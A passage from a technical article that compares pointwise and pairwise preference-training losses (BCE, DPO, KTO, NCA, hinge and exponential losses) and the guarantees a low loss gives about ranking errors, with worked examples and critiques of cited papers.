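log(1 + exp(−m)) = −r_w/2 + r_l/2 + log(2 cosh(m/2)).

Each of the two reward terms depends on only one answer, so they can be averaged separately, as in the BCE loss. The last term still needs two answers to the same prompt, but it is symmetric in them, so the pair needs no preference label. A developer could in principle sample these pairs from a model, but PRO avoids that computation by treating all the unrated answers to a prompt as a single answer, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the rated answers.

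This replaces an inequality with an identity, but single ratings still have to be converted into the right weights. In a full comparison data set, an answer's weight in the pointwise part is its share of wins minus one half, and these weights average to zero over the answers to each prompt. A thumbs-up has to be centred in the same way, by subtracting the average rating of answers to that prompt. If each prompt has only one rated answer, that average must come from other prompts, which brings back the assumption that a thumbs-up means the same thing for every prompt.

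## Which other pointwise losses bound a pairwise loss?

The BCE bound depends on one property of the logistic curve that the hinge loss also has but the exponential and squared losses don't. Two pointwise methods that developers use in place of DPO, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), don't bound the DPO loss either. But a pointwise loss that doesn't bound its pairwise counterpart can still have the same minimum.

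### The condition behind the bound

Tang and colleagues describe a family of pairwise losses f(m), which includes DPO when f is the logistic loss. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), gives SLiC, except that SLiC's original loss also has a supervised term. The squared loss, (m − 1)², gives IPO. Tang and colleagues also list losses that had no preference-training counterpart at the time, such as the exponential loss, exp(−m), and the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)².

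Every such curve has a pointwise version, f(a) + f(−b), where a and b are again the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. Write u for a and v for −b, so that the margin is u + v. The pointwise loss then bounds the pairwise loss on every pair exactly when

f(u + v) ≤ f(u) + f(v) for all u and v.

This property is subadditivity. Here u and v measure how far each answer lies on the correct side of the classifier's threshold, and each is negative when the classifier gets that answer wrong. Shifting both rewards by the same amount changes u and v but not their sum, so the same condition applies to shifted losses.

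A useful test is u = v = −3, which means a reward of −3 for the chosen answer and 3 for the rejected one. The logistic loss and the hinge pass because their pointwise losses are larger than their pairwise losses, at 6.10 against 6.00 for the logistic loss and 8 against 7 for the hinge. The exponential loss fails, with a pointwise loss of 40 and a pairwise loss of 403. The squared loss and the squared hinge also fail, each with a pointwise loss of 32 and a pairwise loss of 49.

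The bound fails when a curve rises too fast. Suppose f is never negative and never increases with the margin, as with all these curves except the squared loss. If v is zero or positive, then f(u + v) ≤ f(u), so the condition holds, and the same argument applies if u is zero or positive. The bound can therefore fail only when both margins are negative, meaning the classifier gets both answers wrong.

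For that case, let s and t be the distances of the two answers from the threshold, and let g(s) = f(−s) be the loss at distance s on the wrong side. If g(s)/s never rises as s grows, then

g(s) ≥ s · g(s + t)/(s + t) and g(t) ≥ t · g(s + t)/(s + t).

Adding the two inequalities gives g(s) + g(t) ≥ g(s + t), which is the subadditivity condition. The ratio g(s)/s is 1 + 1/s for the hinge and 1 + log(1 + exp(−s))/s for the logistic loss. Both ratios decrease as s grows, so both losses meet the condition. Subadditivity also implies that g(ns) ≤ n · g(s) for every positive whole number n, so the loss can't grow faster than in proportion to the distance. The exponential loss and the squared hinge fail the condition because they grow faster than that.

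The pointwise squared loss fails to bound the pairwise loss on well-ranked pairs too. With rewards of 1 and −1, both answers match their pointwise targets, so the pointwise loss is 0. But the margin is 2 and its target is 1, so the pairwise loss is 1. In general, the pairwise loss minus the pointwise loss is 2uv − 1.

Tang and colleagues instead require f to slope downwards at zero, so that training pushes the margin in the right direction. The exponential loss meets this requirement but is not subadditive. They also trace the strength of regularisation to how f behaves at large positive margins. On perfectly separable data, the logistic loss widens the margin without limit, while the hinge loss stops at 1 and the squared loss pulls larger margins back. For decreasing f, the bound depends on how f behaves at negative margins.

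The doubling from the earlier two-answer example applies to every convex f. If each pair has its own delta, the midpoint minimizes the pointwise loss, which becomes 2f(m/2), twice the pairwise loss with β halved. For example, the pointwise hinge reaches zero at a margin of 2, while SLiC's hinge reaches zero at a margin of 1.

### Agreement without a bound

For the exponential loss, the pairwise loss on one pair is exactly the product of the two pointwise terms: exp(−m) = exp(−a) · exp(b). If the pointwise loss, which is the sum of these terms, is S, then the pairwise loss is at most S²/4 by the AM-GM inequality. This bound is below S whenever S is below 4, and S is 2 for the untrained model.

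The product form extends to the total pairwise loss when a data set compares every good example with every bad one. Let R₊ be the sum of exp(−score) over the good examples and R₋ the sum of exp(score) over the bad ones. AdaBoost, a classification algorithm that builds a score from many simple rules, minimises R₊ + R₋. RankBoost, its counterpart for ranking, minimises the sum of exp(−m) over all good-bad pairs, which equals R₊ · R₋.

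Ertekin and Rudin (2011), in *On Equivalence Relationships Between Classification and Ranking Algorithms*, prove that any minimiser of AdaBoost's loss also minimises RankBoost's, provided that the score includes an intercept and finite minimisers exist. They extend a result that Rudin and Schapire published in 2009 to a wider family of losses, which put extra weight on bad examples near the top of the ranking. For AdaBoost itself, AM-GM gives a short proof. Subtracting delta from every score changes the loss to

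R₊ · exp(delta) + R₋ · exp(−delta),

whose minimum over delta is 2√(R₊ · R₋). With the best intercept in place, AdaBoost is minimising twice the square root of RankBoost's loss, and the two have their minimum at the same scores. RankBoost ignores the intercept, so going the other way requires only setting it correctly. Giving bad examples C times the weight multiplies the minimum by √C and doesn't move it, a case that Ertekin and Rudin prove separately.

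The error term in the BCO proof is this same pointwise exponential loss, applied to the shifted rewards. The delta of 3.90 that minimised the average error term in the earlier table of ten pairs is AdaBoost's intercept. But the equivalence doesn't hold for ordinary preference data, because annotators compare answers only within a prompt. The pairwise loss is then a sum of products, one for each prompt, and no longer factors into R₊ · R₋.

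The same authors looked for an equivalence between logistic regression and a ranking version whose loss has the form of the DPO loss. They trained both with the same features on four classification data sets. Logistic regression's pairwise loss levelled off above the ranking version's, even after many more iterations than AdaBoost had needed to match RankBoost. Such an experiment can't rule out slow convergence, but the earlier three-answer example does, because its exact BCE solution doesn't minimize the DPO loss.

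The pointwise squared loss is also nearly equivalent to its pairwise version. Suppose annotators compare n answers to a prompt, every pair equally often, and answer i wins a share w of its comparisons. The pointwise loss is lowest when the answer's reward is 2w − 1. Setting the derivative of the pairwise loss to zero gives a reward of (2w − 1) · (n − 1)/n, plus a constant shared by all the answers. Every pointwise margin is therefore too wide by the same factor, n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two answers and close to 1 for many. One change to β corrects them all, which wasn't possible for the logistic loss with five answers. Minimizing either of these two pointwise losses can therefore give the right margins even though neither bounds its pairwise version, whereas the pointwise logistic loss is a bound with the wrong minimum.

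### How KTO scores an answer

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives its loss for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value risky outcomes. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and value rises less steeply as a gain grows. People also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, by a factor of 2.25 for the median person in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with money.

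KTO keeps the reference point but replaces the original power curve, which is numerically unstable in training, with a sigmoid. Write z_ref for the reference point on the scale of the implicit reward r. The value of an answer is

sigmoid(r − z_ref) if it is good, and sigmoid(z_ref − r) if it is bad,

and its loss is a weight times (1 − value). The weights for good and bad answers take over the role of loss aversion, and both are 1 by default. Replacing the value by its logarithm, and dropping the constant, would turn KTO into the BCE loss with delta at z_ref.

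The reference point is β times KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers. In DPO, the rejected answer is the reference point for the chosen one. Sampling fresh answers at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate the KL by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, averaging the log-ratios of the policy's and reference model's probabilities, and replacing a negative average with zero. They avoid the matching answers because people selected those for being good or bad, which makes their rewards unusually large. Gradients don't flow through the estimate.

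Jung and colleagues object to the clipping at zero. The average implicit reward of the reference policy's answers drifts below zero as the policy learns, but a clipped reference point can't go below zero. They found that z_ref collapsed to zero early in a training run. Clipping does suit the quantity KTO is meant to estimate, since KL(π ‖ π_ref) is never negative. But the rated answers usually don't come from the current policy, so the average reward of the policy's own answers may be a poor boundary between good and bad rated answers.

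(Jung and colleagues' printed formula for z_ref also omits β, which would make the reference point ten times too high at a β of 0.1. They ran an existing implementation of KTO, so their results may not be affected.)

### Where KTO fits among the losses

Suppose both weights are 1 and both answers in a pair have the same z_ref. With a and b now measured from z_ref, the KTO loss of the pair is

sigmoid(−a) + sigmoid(b).

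If the policy misranks the pair or ties it, then a ≤ b, so sigmoid(−a) ≥ sigmoid(−b) = 1 − sigmoid(b), and the loss is at least 1. If the policy ranks the pair correctly, the ranking error is 0 and the loss is positive. The KTO loss is therefore an upper bound on the ranking error.

For the other side, let p be the probability that the classifier gives to an answer's correct label. KTO charges 1 − p for that answer and BCE charges −log p, which is larger for every p below 1. Adding the two answers gives

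ranking error ≤ KTO loss < BCE loss,

where delta in the BCE loss equals z_ref. Unequal weights can break this chain. With a weight of 1.5 on good answers, for example, KTO charges 0.15 for a good answer with p = 0.9 and BCE charges 0.105.

The DPO loss lies below the BCE loss, but it can be above or below the KTO loss. When both rewards are at the reference point, the KTO loss is 1 and the DPO loss is 0.69. With rewards of −4 for the chosen answer and 4 for the rejected one, the KTO loss is 1.96 and the DPO loss is 8.00. No constant multiple of the KTO loss bounds the DPO loss, because the KTO loss of a pair never exceeds 2 and the DPO loss is unbounded. The KTO loss can also be much larger than the DPO loss. With rewards of 15 for the chosen answer and 5 for the rejected one, the KTO loss is 0.99 and the DPO loss is 0.00005.

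KTO does bound a different pairwise loss, 1 − sigmoid(m), which under the Bradley-Terry model is the probability that the rejected answer wins. The bound holds because the sigmoid curve is subadditive. When the classifier gets both answers wrong, each KTO term is above one half, so their sum is above 1, which no probability can exceed. In the other cases, the earlier argument for decreasing curves applies. The Savage loss on Tang and colleagues' list, 1/(1 + exp(m))², is the square of 1 − sigmoid(m), and it also passes the g(s)/s test. It isn't convex, because it levels off at 1 for badly misranked pairs, although they group it with the convex losses.

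### Badly scored answers and wrong labels

KTO and BCE differ most on answers that the policy scores low. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the reward of an answer labeled good.

| Reward minus reference point | BCE push | KTO push |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

For a good answer, the BCE gradient with respect to the reward r, measured from the reference point, has magnitude sigmoid(−r). KTO multiplies this by sigmoid(r). Both gradients are small when a good answer has a high reward, but KTO's is also small when the reward is very low. At r = −4, it is 56 times smaller than BCE's. For bad answers the signs reverse, so the same gap appears at r = 4.

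Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as protection against noise, since an answer labelled good may be mislabelled if the policy gives it a very low probability. They acknowledge that the same effect may keep the policy from learning hard but correctly labelled answers. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to anyone who wants every example to contribute to training. Neither loss distinguishes wrong labels from hard examples. Lowering β weakens the effect in KTO by bringing rewards closer to the reference point. For an answer whose log-ratio is 40 below the reference point, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the gradient with respect to the log-probability about three times larger.

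For random errors, KTO's advantage is exact. An answer's KTO loss under a good label and its KTO loss under a bad label always add up to 1. If errors flip a share e of all labels at random, the expected loss becomes

e + (1 − 2e) · (loss with correct labels).

For a given reference point, label errors don't move the minimum as long as their rate e is below one half. They do pull BCE's rewards towards the threshold, because the sum of the BCE losses under the two labels grows as the reward moves away from it. If 10% of the labels on an excellent answer are wrong, the logit that minimizes BCE is log 9, or about 2.20, however good the answer is.

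The same arithmetic prevents KTO from learning how strongly people approve of an answer. If a share p of ratings are thumbs-up, the expected KTO loss is p + (1 − 2p) · sigmoid(r − z_ref). An infinite reward minimizes this loss for any p above one half, so the best reward is the same at 51% as at 99%. BCE's best logit is the log-odds of p, which differs between the two.

This matters for a theorem that Ethayarajh and colleagues offer in KTO's favour. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and 60% of annotators prefer A while 40% prefer B. DPO with a β of 0.1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference policy favoured B by more than 58 to 1, the DPO optimum still favours B, the minority's choice. Each KTO update, with equal weights, makes A more likely relative to B. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as a better worst case for KTO, which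 is right if the aim is to follow the majority. But under the RLHF objective, DPO's answer is correct, because a 60% majority is weak evidence and the KL penalty is meant to stop such evidence from overturning the reference policy. KTO's updates towards A shrink but never reverse, so the policy keeps moving towards A until training ends.

### Noise Contrastive Alignment

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) derives two losses from the same kinds of objective that Ma and Collins compared for noise-contrastive estimation. InfoNCA trains a model to identify which of several answers came from the optimal policy. With two answers and a strict preference, it is exactly the DPO loss. NCA trains the model to identify whether a single answer came from the optimal policy or the reference policy. Since InfoNCA reduces to DPO, we might expect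 NCA to bound the DPO loss as BCE does.

For a prompt with K scored answers, NCA gives each answer two opposing terms. One raises its reward, with a weight that grows with the answer's score, and the other lowers it, with a weight of 1/K. With two answers and all of the first weight on the better one, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−a)) + ½ log(1 + exp(a)) + ½ log(1 + exp(b)).

The chosen answer appears twice because it serves as both the optimal policy's output and one of two samples from the reference policy. Jung and colleagues copy this loss but omit the original's correct minus sign inside the last two sigmoids, which turns exp(a) and exp(b) into exp(−a) and exp(−b). Training on their version would raise the rejected answer's reward as well as the chosen one's.

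NCA bounds the DPO loss on every correctly ranked pair, but only because NCA is always above 0.955, while the DPO loss of a correctly ranked pair is below 0.693. The 0.955 is the minimum sum of NCA's two terms for the chosen answer, reached when that answer's reward is log 2. The bound fails on badly misranked pairs. For example, when the chosen answer's reward is −4 and the rejected answer's is 4, NCA is 6.04 and DPO is 8.00. When the rewards are −a and a, the bound fails once a exceeds a value very close to 1.

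The NCA loss doesn't bound the DPO loss because it gives the rejected answer a weight of only one half. As that answer's reward grows, the DPO loss rises by 1 for each unit and the NCA loss by only one half. Doubling the NCA loss restores the bound, since twice the NCA loss is larger than the BCE loss. But twice the NCA loss never falls below 1.91, so it can't guarantee any improvement on the untrained model's DPO loss of 0.693.

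Chen and colleagues designed NCA to stop chosen answers from becoming less probable during training. Asadi and colleagues attribute that decline to DPO setting only one condition for two probabilities. In their example, the reference policy gives the two answers 2% and 1%, and the loss requires only that the first become 20 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 40% and 2% satisfy this, and so do 0.1% and 0.005%. NCA sets a separate target for each answer. The target for the chosen answer is log 2, which corresponds to an optimal policy that always gives that answer and a reference policy that gives it half the time.

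NCA's two-answer loss splits into a part for the chosen answer and a part for the rejected one, so a developer could average each part over a separate log, under the same condition on the prompts as for BCE. Jung and colleagues rule out NCA for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it needs several answers per prompt. Their objection applies to the version with scores, whose weights depend on all the answers to a prompt.

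### The losses side by side

Each counterexample in the table lists the chosen reward, the rejected reward, the pointwise loss and the pairwise loss, in that order. KTO uses equal weights and a reference point of zero.

| Pointwise loss | Pairwise counterpart | Does it bound the counterpart? | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (BCE) | DPO | Yes | None |
| Hinge | SLiC, without its supervised term | Yes | None |
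| KTO | 1 − sigmoid(m) | Yes | None |
| KTO | DPO | No | −4 and 4: 1.96 against 8.00 |
| Savage | Savage loss of the margin | Yes | None |
| NCA | DPO | No | −4 and 4: 6.04 against 8.00 |
| Squared | IPO | No | 1 and −1: 0 against 1 |
| Squared hinge | Squared hinge of the margin | No | −3 and 3: 32 against 49 |
| Exponential (AdaBoost) | RankBoost | No | −3 and 3: 40 against 403 |

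## What does a low loss guarantee about ranking errors?

A low DPO or BCE loss limits the ranking error, which is the share of pairs that the model misranks or ties. But the limit is useful only when annotators agree on most pairs, because otherwise neither loss can fall far enough. For noisier data, theorists have proved guarantees about regret, which is how far a loss is above its lowest achievable value. These guarantees hold for the DPO loss, and for the BCE loss on some kinds of data. A 2026 paper argues that the guarantees fail for neural networks, although its proof relies on an unusual worst case.

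### From a loss to an error rate

Whenever a policy misranks or ties a pair, the margin m is zero or negative, so the pair's DPO loss is at least log 2. Correctly ranked pairs have a positive loss. Averaging over pairs gives

ranking error ≤ DPO loss / log 2.

The BCE loss is larger than the DPO loss, so dividing it by log 2 also gives a valid bound. A direct argument gives a bound twice as good. By the convexity argument used earlier for the halved bound, a pair's BCE loss is at least 2 log(1 + exp(−m/2)), which is at least 2 log 2 when m is zero or negative. Therefore

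ranking error ≤ BCE loss / (2 log 2),

whatever reward shift the two answers share. The table shows how low each loss must be to guarantee a given ranking error.

| Guaranteed ranking error | DPO loss | BCE loss, direct bound | BCE loss, bound through DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.347 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| 25% | 0.173 | 0.347 | 0.173 |
| 10% | 0.069 | 0.139 | 0.069 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

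A DPO loss of 0.693 or more, or a BCE loss of 1.386 or more, guarantees nothing about the ranking error. An untrained policy has exactly these losses, and its ranking error is 100% because it ties every pair and ties count as errors.

The constants can't be improved. A DPO loss of 0.2 allows a ranking error of up to 29%, and a policy can get arbitrarily close to that limit by tying 29% of the pairs and separating the rest by very wide margins. But a high loss doesn't imply many errors. A policy with a margin of 0.01 on every pair ranks all of them correctly, yet its DPO loss of 0.688 guarantees only an error of at most 99.3%.

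Disagreement between annotators makes the bounds much weaker. If 75% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the lowest possible DPO loss is 0.562. That loss guarantees only that the ranking error is at most 81%, although a policy that ranks A first disagrees with just 25% of the labels. With 90% agreement, the guarantee is at most 47% and the actual error is 10%. The BCE bound has the same limits, because on two-answer data the lowest BCE loss is twice the lowest DPO loss. Neither bound can guarantee an error below one half unless at least about 89% of annotators agree.

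For a policy that minimises the BCE loss, the bound on ranking errors taken directly from that loss can be tighter than the one from the policy's DPO loss. At 75% agreement, such a policy has a BCE loss of 1.125, which guarantees an error rate of at most 81%, and a DPO loss of 0.655, which guarantees at most 94%.

### Measuring from the lowest achievable loss

Regret removes the part of the loss that comes from disagreement. In the 75% example, the policy that ranks A first has a ranking error of 25% but a ranking regret of zero, because no policy can do better. From here on, a tie counts as half an error, as is usual in this theory. If a tie counted as a full error, a policy could have zero DPO regret but a large ranking regret on a pair of equally popular answers.

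Suppose a share p of annotators, more than half, prefer A to B. Ranking A first gives an error of 1 − p and ranking B first gives an error of p, so the wrong order costs a ranking regret of 2p − 1. The average DPO loss is convex in the margin, and its minimum lies on the correct side of zero. A policy with the wrong order therefore has at least the loss it would have at a margin of zero, which is log 2. Its DPO regret is at least

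log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) ≥ (2p − 1)² / 2.

The last step is a case of Pinsker's inequality, which says that a KL divergence is at least twice the squared difference between two probabilities, here p and one half. So the DPO regret is at least half the square of the ranking regret. The square root is concave, so averaging over pairs gives

ranking regret ≤ √(2 · DPO regret).

A DPO regret of 0.01 thus limits the ranking regret to 0.14, or 14 percentage points. This kind of argument is called calibration, and its standard form comes from Zhang (2004) and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006). Agarwal (2012) restates the 2006 bound for logistic loss, with the same constant, in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*.

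The bound has a square root because misranking a pair adds little to the DPO loss when annotators are almost evenly split on it. If 57% prefer A in every pair, a policy with a tiny margin in the wrong direction everywhere has a DPO regret of just under 0.01 and a ranking regret of 0.14. When annotators always agree, no pair can be misranked with so little added loss. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) proves that the ranking regret is then at most the logistic regret divided by log 2, so a regret of 0.01 allows a ranking regret of only 0.014. For noisy labels, the paper's bound is 2√regret, slightly looser than the one above.

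The calibration bound assumes that the lowest achievable loss is the one obtained by choosing the best margin for every pair separately. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a single reward function can produce all those margins because the log-odds add up. The best margin between A and C is the sum of the best margins between A and B and between B and C. With the hinge loss, if annotators usually prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, the best margin for each pair is 1. No set of scores can produce all three margins, because the first two would make the margin between A and C equal to 2.

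As a result, minimising the pairwise hinge loss can give the wrong ranking, as Gao and Zhou prove. In one example that meets their conditions, three equally common answers receive a thumbs-up 40%, 50% and 70% of the time, and the data compares thumbs-up answers with thumbs-down ones. The hinge loss is lowest at scores of 0, 0 and 1, which tie the first two answers. Gao and Zhou also prove that a pairwise loss is consistent if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing with a negative slope at zero. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses all meet these conditions. Consistency is therefore a different property from the bound in the previous section. The pointwise hinge loss bounds its pairwise version, even though that version is inconsistent. The exponential and squared hinge losses lack the bound but are consistent as pairwise losses.

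For ordinary classification, where each example has its own logit, the hinge loss is consistent, and its guarantee scales linearly with the regret rather than with its square root. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, get the same linear guarantee from a smooth loss by making it linear between −1 and 1.

None of these regret bounds can certify a particular trained model, because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on real preference data. A DPO loss of 0.6 could be close to optimal or far from it.

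### When each answer has its own label

The BCE loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, but the BCE regret can be smaller than the DPO regret. In the earlier examples with comparison data, some policies had zero BCE regret but positive DPO regret, and one of them ranked the answers in the wrong order.

The result is better when each answer has its own independent label, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Learning theorists call this task bipartite ranking. The ranking error is the chance that a random good answer scores below a random bad one. One minus this error is the AUC, a common measure of classifier quality.

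Suppose the loss gives good and bad answers equal total weight. The BCE loss is the DPO loss plus the gap, and the gap for a pair is −log t, where t is the classifier's probability that exactly one of the two answers is good. Let s be the true probability of that event. A pair with one good and one bad answer arises by drawing two rated answers independently and keeping them if their labels differ, which happens half the time. The average gap exceeds its value under the true probabilities by the average of log(s/t) over the kept pairs. By Jensen's inequality, this excess is at least

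−log(average of t/s over kept pairs) = −log(2 · average of t over all drawn pairs).

If the classifier's average probability of "good" is μ, the average of t over all drawn pairs is 2μ(1 − μ), which is at most one half. The expression is therefore never negative, and no classifier has a smaller average gap than the true one. The true log-odds also minimise the DPO loss on these pairs, so the BCE regret is the sum of the DPO regret and a non-negative excess in the gap:

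DPO regret ≤ BCE regret.

Kotlowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier proved this inequality in 2011, according to Agarwal. They stated it for a balanced loss, which is half the BCE loss here, so their version has a factor of 2. Combining it with the calibration bound gives ranking regret ≤ √(2 · BCE regret), the same guarantee as for DPO.

Agarwal objects that the balanced loss depends on the true share of good items, which a training program has to estimate. Her own bound uses the ordinary average over all items. If g is the share of good items, then

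ranking regret ≤ √(regret of the average loss) / (√2 · g(1 − g)).

The proof has three steps. First, if a classifier ranks two items in the wrong order, its errors on their probabilities must add up to at least the difference between the true probabilities. The ranking regret is therefore at most the average absolute error divided by g(1 − g). Second, the average absolute error is no larger than the root mean squared error. Third, by Pinsker's inequality, the logistic regret is at least twice the mean squared error, which produces the √2 in the denominator.

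With equal numbers of good and bad items, a logistic regret of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.28 on the ranking regret under Agarwal's result. The balanced route gives 0.20 for the same classifier, whose BCE regret is 0.02 because the BCE loss adds the averages for good and bad items. If 90% of the items are good, Agarwal's bound rises to 0.79. For this bound to guarantee a ranking regret below 0.1, the logistic regret would have to be below 0.00125 with equal numbers of good and bad items, and below 0.00016 with 90% good items.

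A small example suggests that the constant is reasonable. Half the items are good with probability 55% and half with probability 45%, and a classifier scores the worse group very slightly higher. Its logistic regret is 0.0050, which gives a bound of 0.20 on the ranking regret, twice the actual 0.10. Agarwal also improves the exponent for data in which few items have nearly equal probabilities of being good. Under the strictest version of this condition, the exponent approaches 2/3 instead of 1/2.

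A drawback of bipartite ranking for language models is that its pairs may combine answers to different prompts. In the earlier example with an 80/20 split between writing and coding, a classifier that recognises only the topic has a bipartite ranking error of 20%, even though it gives all answers to the same prompt the same score.

The inequality between the two regrets also holds for pairs within a prompt if the prompts have the same distribution in both sets of ratings, because the proof then applies to each prompt separately. But the regret must be measured relative to the best classifier for each prompt, which a policy may never get close to if its single delta doesn't suit every prompt.

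### From the right order to the right policy

The best policy's probabilities depend on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, so ranking answers correctly is not enough to find it. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies how to recover that policy without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance that one answer beats another is an increasing function of their reward difference, but the function can be unknown.

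Kallus fixes the policy's average divergence from the reference policy instead of fixing β. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant for each prompt, then leaves the best policy unchanged. By Theorem 2, the error in the policy's probabilities is at most a constant times the error in its implicit rewards, after the rescaling and shifting that make the reward error smallest. One of the paper's three training methods learns these rewards through bipartite ranking. The natural items to rank are whole comparisons, each labeled by which answer won.

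Using rankings to get from a surrogate loss to a policy can give a weak guarantee. As a rough calculation, suppose the margins have a typical error of ε. Most of the policy's ranking errors are then between items whose true margins differ by less than about ε. If these errors affect a share of about ε of the pairs and each adds a regret of about ε, the ranking regret is about ε². The reward error is therefore on the order of the square root of the ranking regret, and the ranking regret is bounded only by the square root of the surrogate regret. The policy error would then shrink with the fourth root of the surrogate regret, so halving it would require a surrogate regret 16 times smaller.

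If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, DPO avoids one of these square roots. Pinsker's inequality bounds the error in the predicted preference probabilities by the square root of half the DPO regret, so the regret only has to fall by a factor of four to halve the bound. Kallus's theorem assumes that the reference policy gives each answer either zero probability or at least some fixed minimum. For long texts that minimum is tiny, so the constant in the theorem's bound may be large.

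### Guarantees for a restricted class of models

The calibration bound compares a policy with the best possible scoring function. A particular neural network may be unable to represent that function, so a guarantee for its class of models should compare it with the best model in the class. H-consistency, where H stands for the class, is a guarantee of this kind:

ranking regret ≤ Γ(surrogate regret),

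where both regrets are relative to the best model in H. Γ is a function that equals zero at zero, and the same Γ must work for every model in the class and every distribution of data. The full definition adds a correction to each side, the minimisability gap, for classes in which no single model is best on every pair at once.

Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that no useful Γ exists for the DPO loss under two main conditions. The class of models must be regular, meaning that for any pair of answers and either order, some model in the class ranks them in that order. The class must also be equicontinuous, which here means that for any ε above zero, some prompt has two different answers whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in the class. This is weaker than the usual definition, which requires all the functions in a class to change little between nearby inputs.

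The proof of their Theorem 4.3 places all the data on such a pair and always labels the second answer as preferred. A model that scores everything zero, as an untrained policy does, has a DPO loss of log 2. No other model in the class can do much better, because every margin is below ε. With ε = 0.01 on the scale of the implicit reward, the lowest possible loss is above 0.688, so the zero model's DPO regret is below 0.005. But its ranking regret is 1, because the paper counts a tie as a vote for the first answer, and some other model in the class ranks the pair correctly. Making ε smaller brings the DPO regret arbitrarily close to zero while the ranking regret stays at 1, so Γ must be at least 1 everywhere, which makes the bound vacuous.

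The argument doesn't depend on the unusual treatment of ties, because regularity also guarantees a model that ranks the pair strictly the wrong way. That model's DPO regret is below ε, because its margin and the best model's margin are both smaller than ε in absolute value. The same construction works for the BCE loss, where the zero model's regret is at most about ε/2 if both answers have the same delta.

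This result is consistent with the earlier bounds because the theorem concerns a class whose best model has also learned almost nothing. If every scoring function were allowed, the lowest possible loss on this pair would be zero, and the zero model's DPO regret would be 0.693 instead of 0.005. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the ranking error can stay arbitrarily high even as training drives the surrogate loss to zero. That is false for the DPO loss, because the ranking error is at most the loss divided by log 2.

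It is also doubtful that language models meet both conditions. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length make the number of possible pairs enormous but finite. Regularity requires that for each pair, some model in the class scores the two answers differently, so the largest score difference the class can produce is above zero for every pair. Because there are finitely many pairs, the smallest of these largest differences is also above zero, which violates equicontinuity for any ε below it. That smallest value could be tiny if the network's weights are limited, so a guarantee for every data distribution might exist but be too weak to use. This concern largely disappears if a model can scale its logits without limit, as Mohri and Zhong assume elsewhere in the paper.

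Finite data can be an exception, as Theorem 5.5 of the same paper shows. The theorem assumes a finite set of pairs, labels that never contradict each other, and a model class whose logits can be scaled up once some model ranks every pair correctly. Under these assumptions, driving the DPO loss to zero also removes every ranking error. The basic bound gives a simple version of this result. In a set of N equally common pairs, one misranked pair adds at least log 2 / N to the average loss, so an average below that value means that no pair is misranked. For 10,000 pairs the threshold is about 0.00007, which training could reach only by fitting almost every label with a wide margin.

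### Requiring a margin

Near-ties cause the problem in Theorem 4.3, so Mohri and Zhong next consider classes in which every model separates every pair by at least γ. They measure γ on log-probability ratios, so the corresponding margin between implicit rewards is βγ. If the class also contains models that reach margins of exactly γ in either direction, then

ranking regret ≤ DPO regret / (βγ),

apart from the minimisability gaps. To see why, suppose a share p of annotators, more than half, prefer A. A model that ranks B first has a margin of −βγ or less, while another model in the class has a margin of +βγ. The average DPO loss differs by at least (2p − 1) · βγ between them, and the ranking regret of the mistake is 2p − 1. With β at 0.1 and γ at 10, a DPO regret of 0.01 limits the ranking regret to 0.01. With γ at 1, the limit is 0.1.

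No DPO run starts with a model in such a class, because an untrained policy gives both responses in every pair the same score. Mohri and Zhong point out another obstacle for continuous models. If a model prefers A for one prompt and B for another, and the prompts can vary continuously, the score difference must be zero for some prompt between them.

They therefore put the margin into the loss. Writing k for the required margin between implicit rewards, the margin-shifted loss is log(1 + exp(k − m)). A misranked pair costs at least log(1 + exp(k)), so

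ranking error ≤ shifted loss / log(1 + exp(k)).

When k is zero, this is the bound from the start of the section. A positive k lowers the contribution of misranked pairs to the bound and raises that of correctly ranked pairs. For example, raising k from 0 to 2 reduces the contribution of a pair with a margin of −5 from 7.2 to 3.3, but increases that of a pair with a margin of 2 from 0.18 to 0.33. If a model's margins can't exceed some limit, the bound approaches 100% as k grows.

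Another weakness of the margin-shifted bound is that it doesn't replace the calibration bound on noisy data. Its regret version (Theorem 6.2) contains an additional term, the margin approximation gap, which equals the lowest shifted loss divided by log(1 + exp(k)), minus the lowest ranking error. If 75% of annotators prefer one answer and k is 1, this term is 0.51 even for a model that can represent any reward, and raising k never brings it below 0.25. At k = 1, the bound therefore guarantees only that a policy with the lowest possible shifted loss has a ranking regret of at most 51 percentage points, while the calibration bound guarantees zero regret for a policy with the lowest possible DPO loss.

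A fixed margin also forces a model to separate answers that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong's Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO) makes the margin k proportional to the distance in meaning between the two answers, so it is identical to DPO when that distance is zero.

### What the margin experiments found

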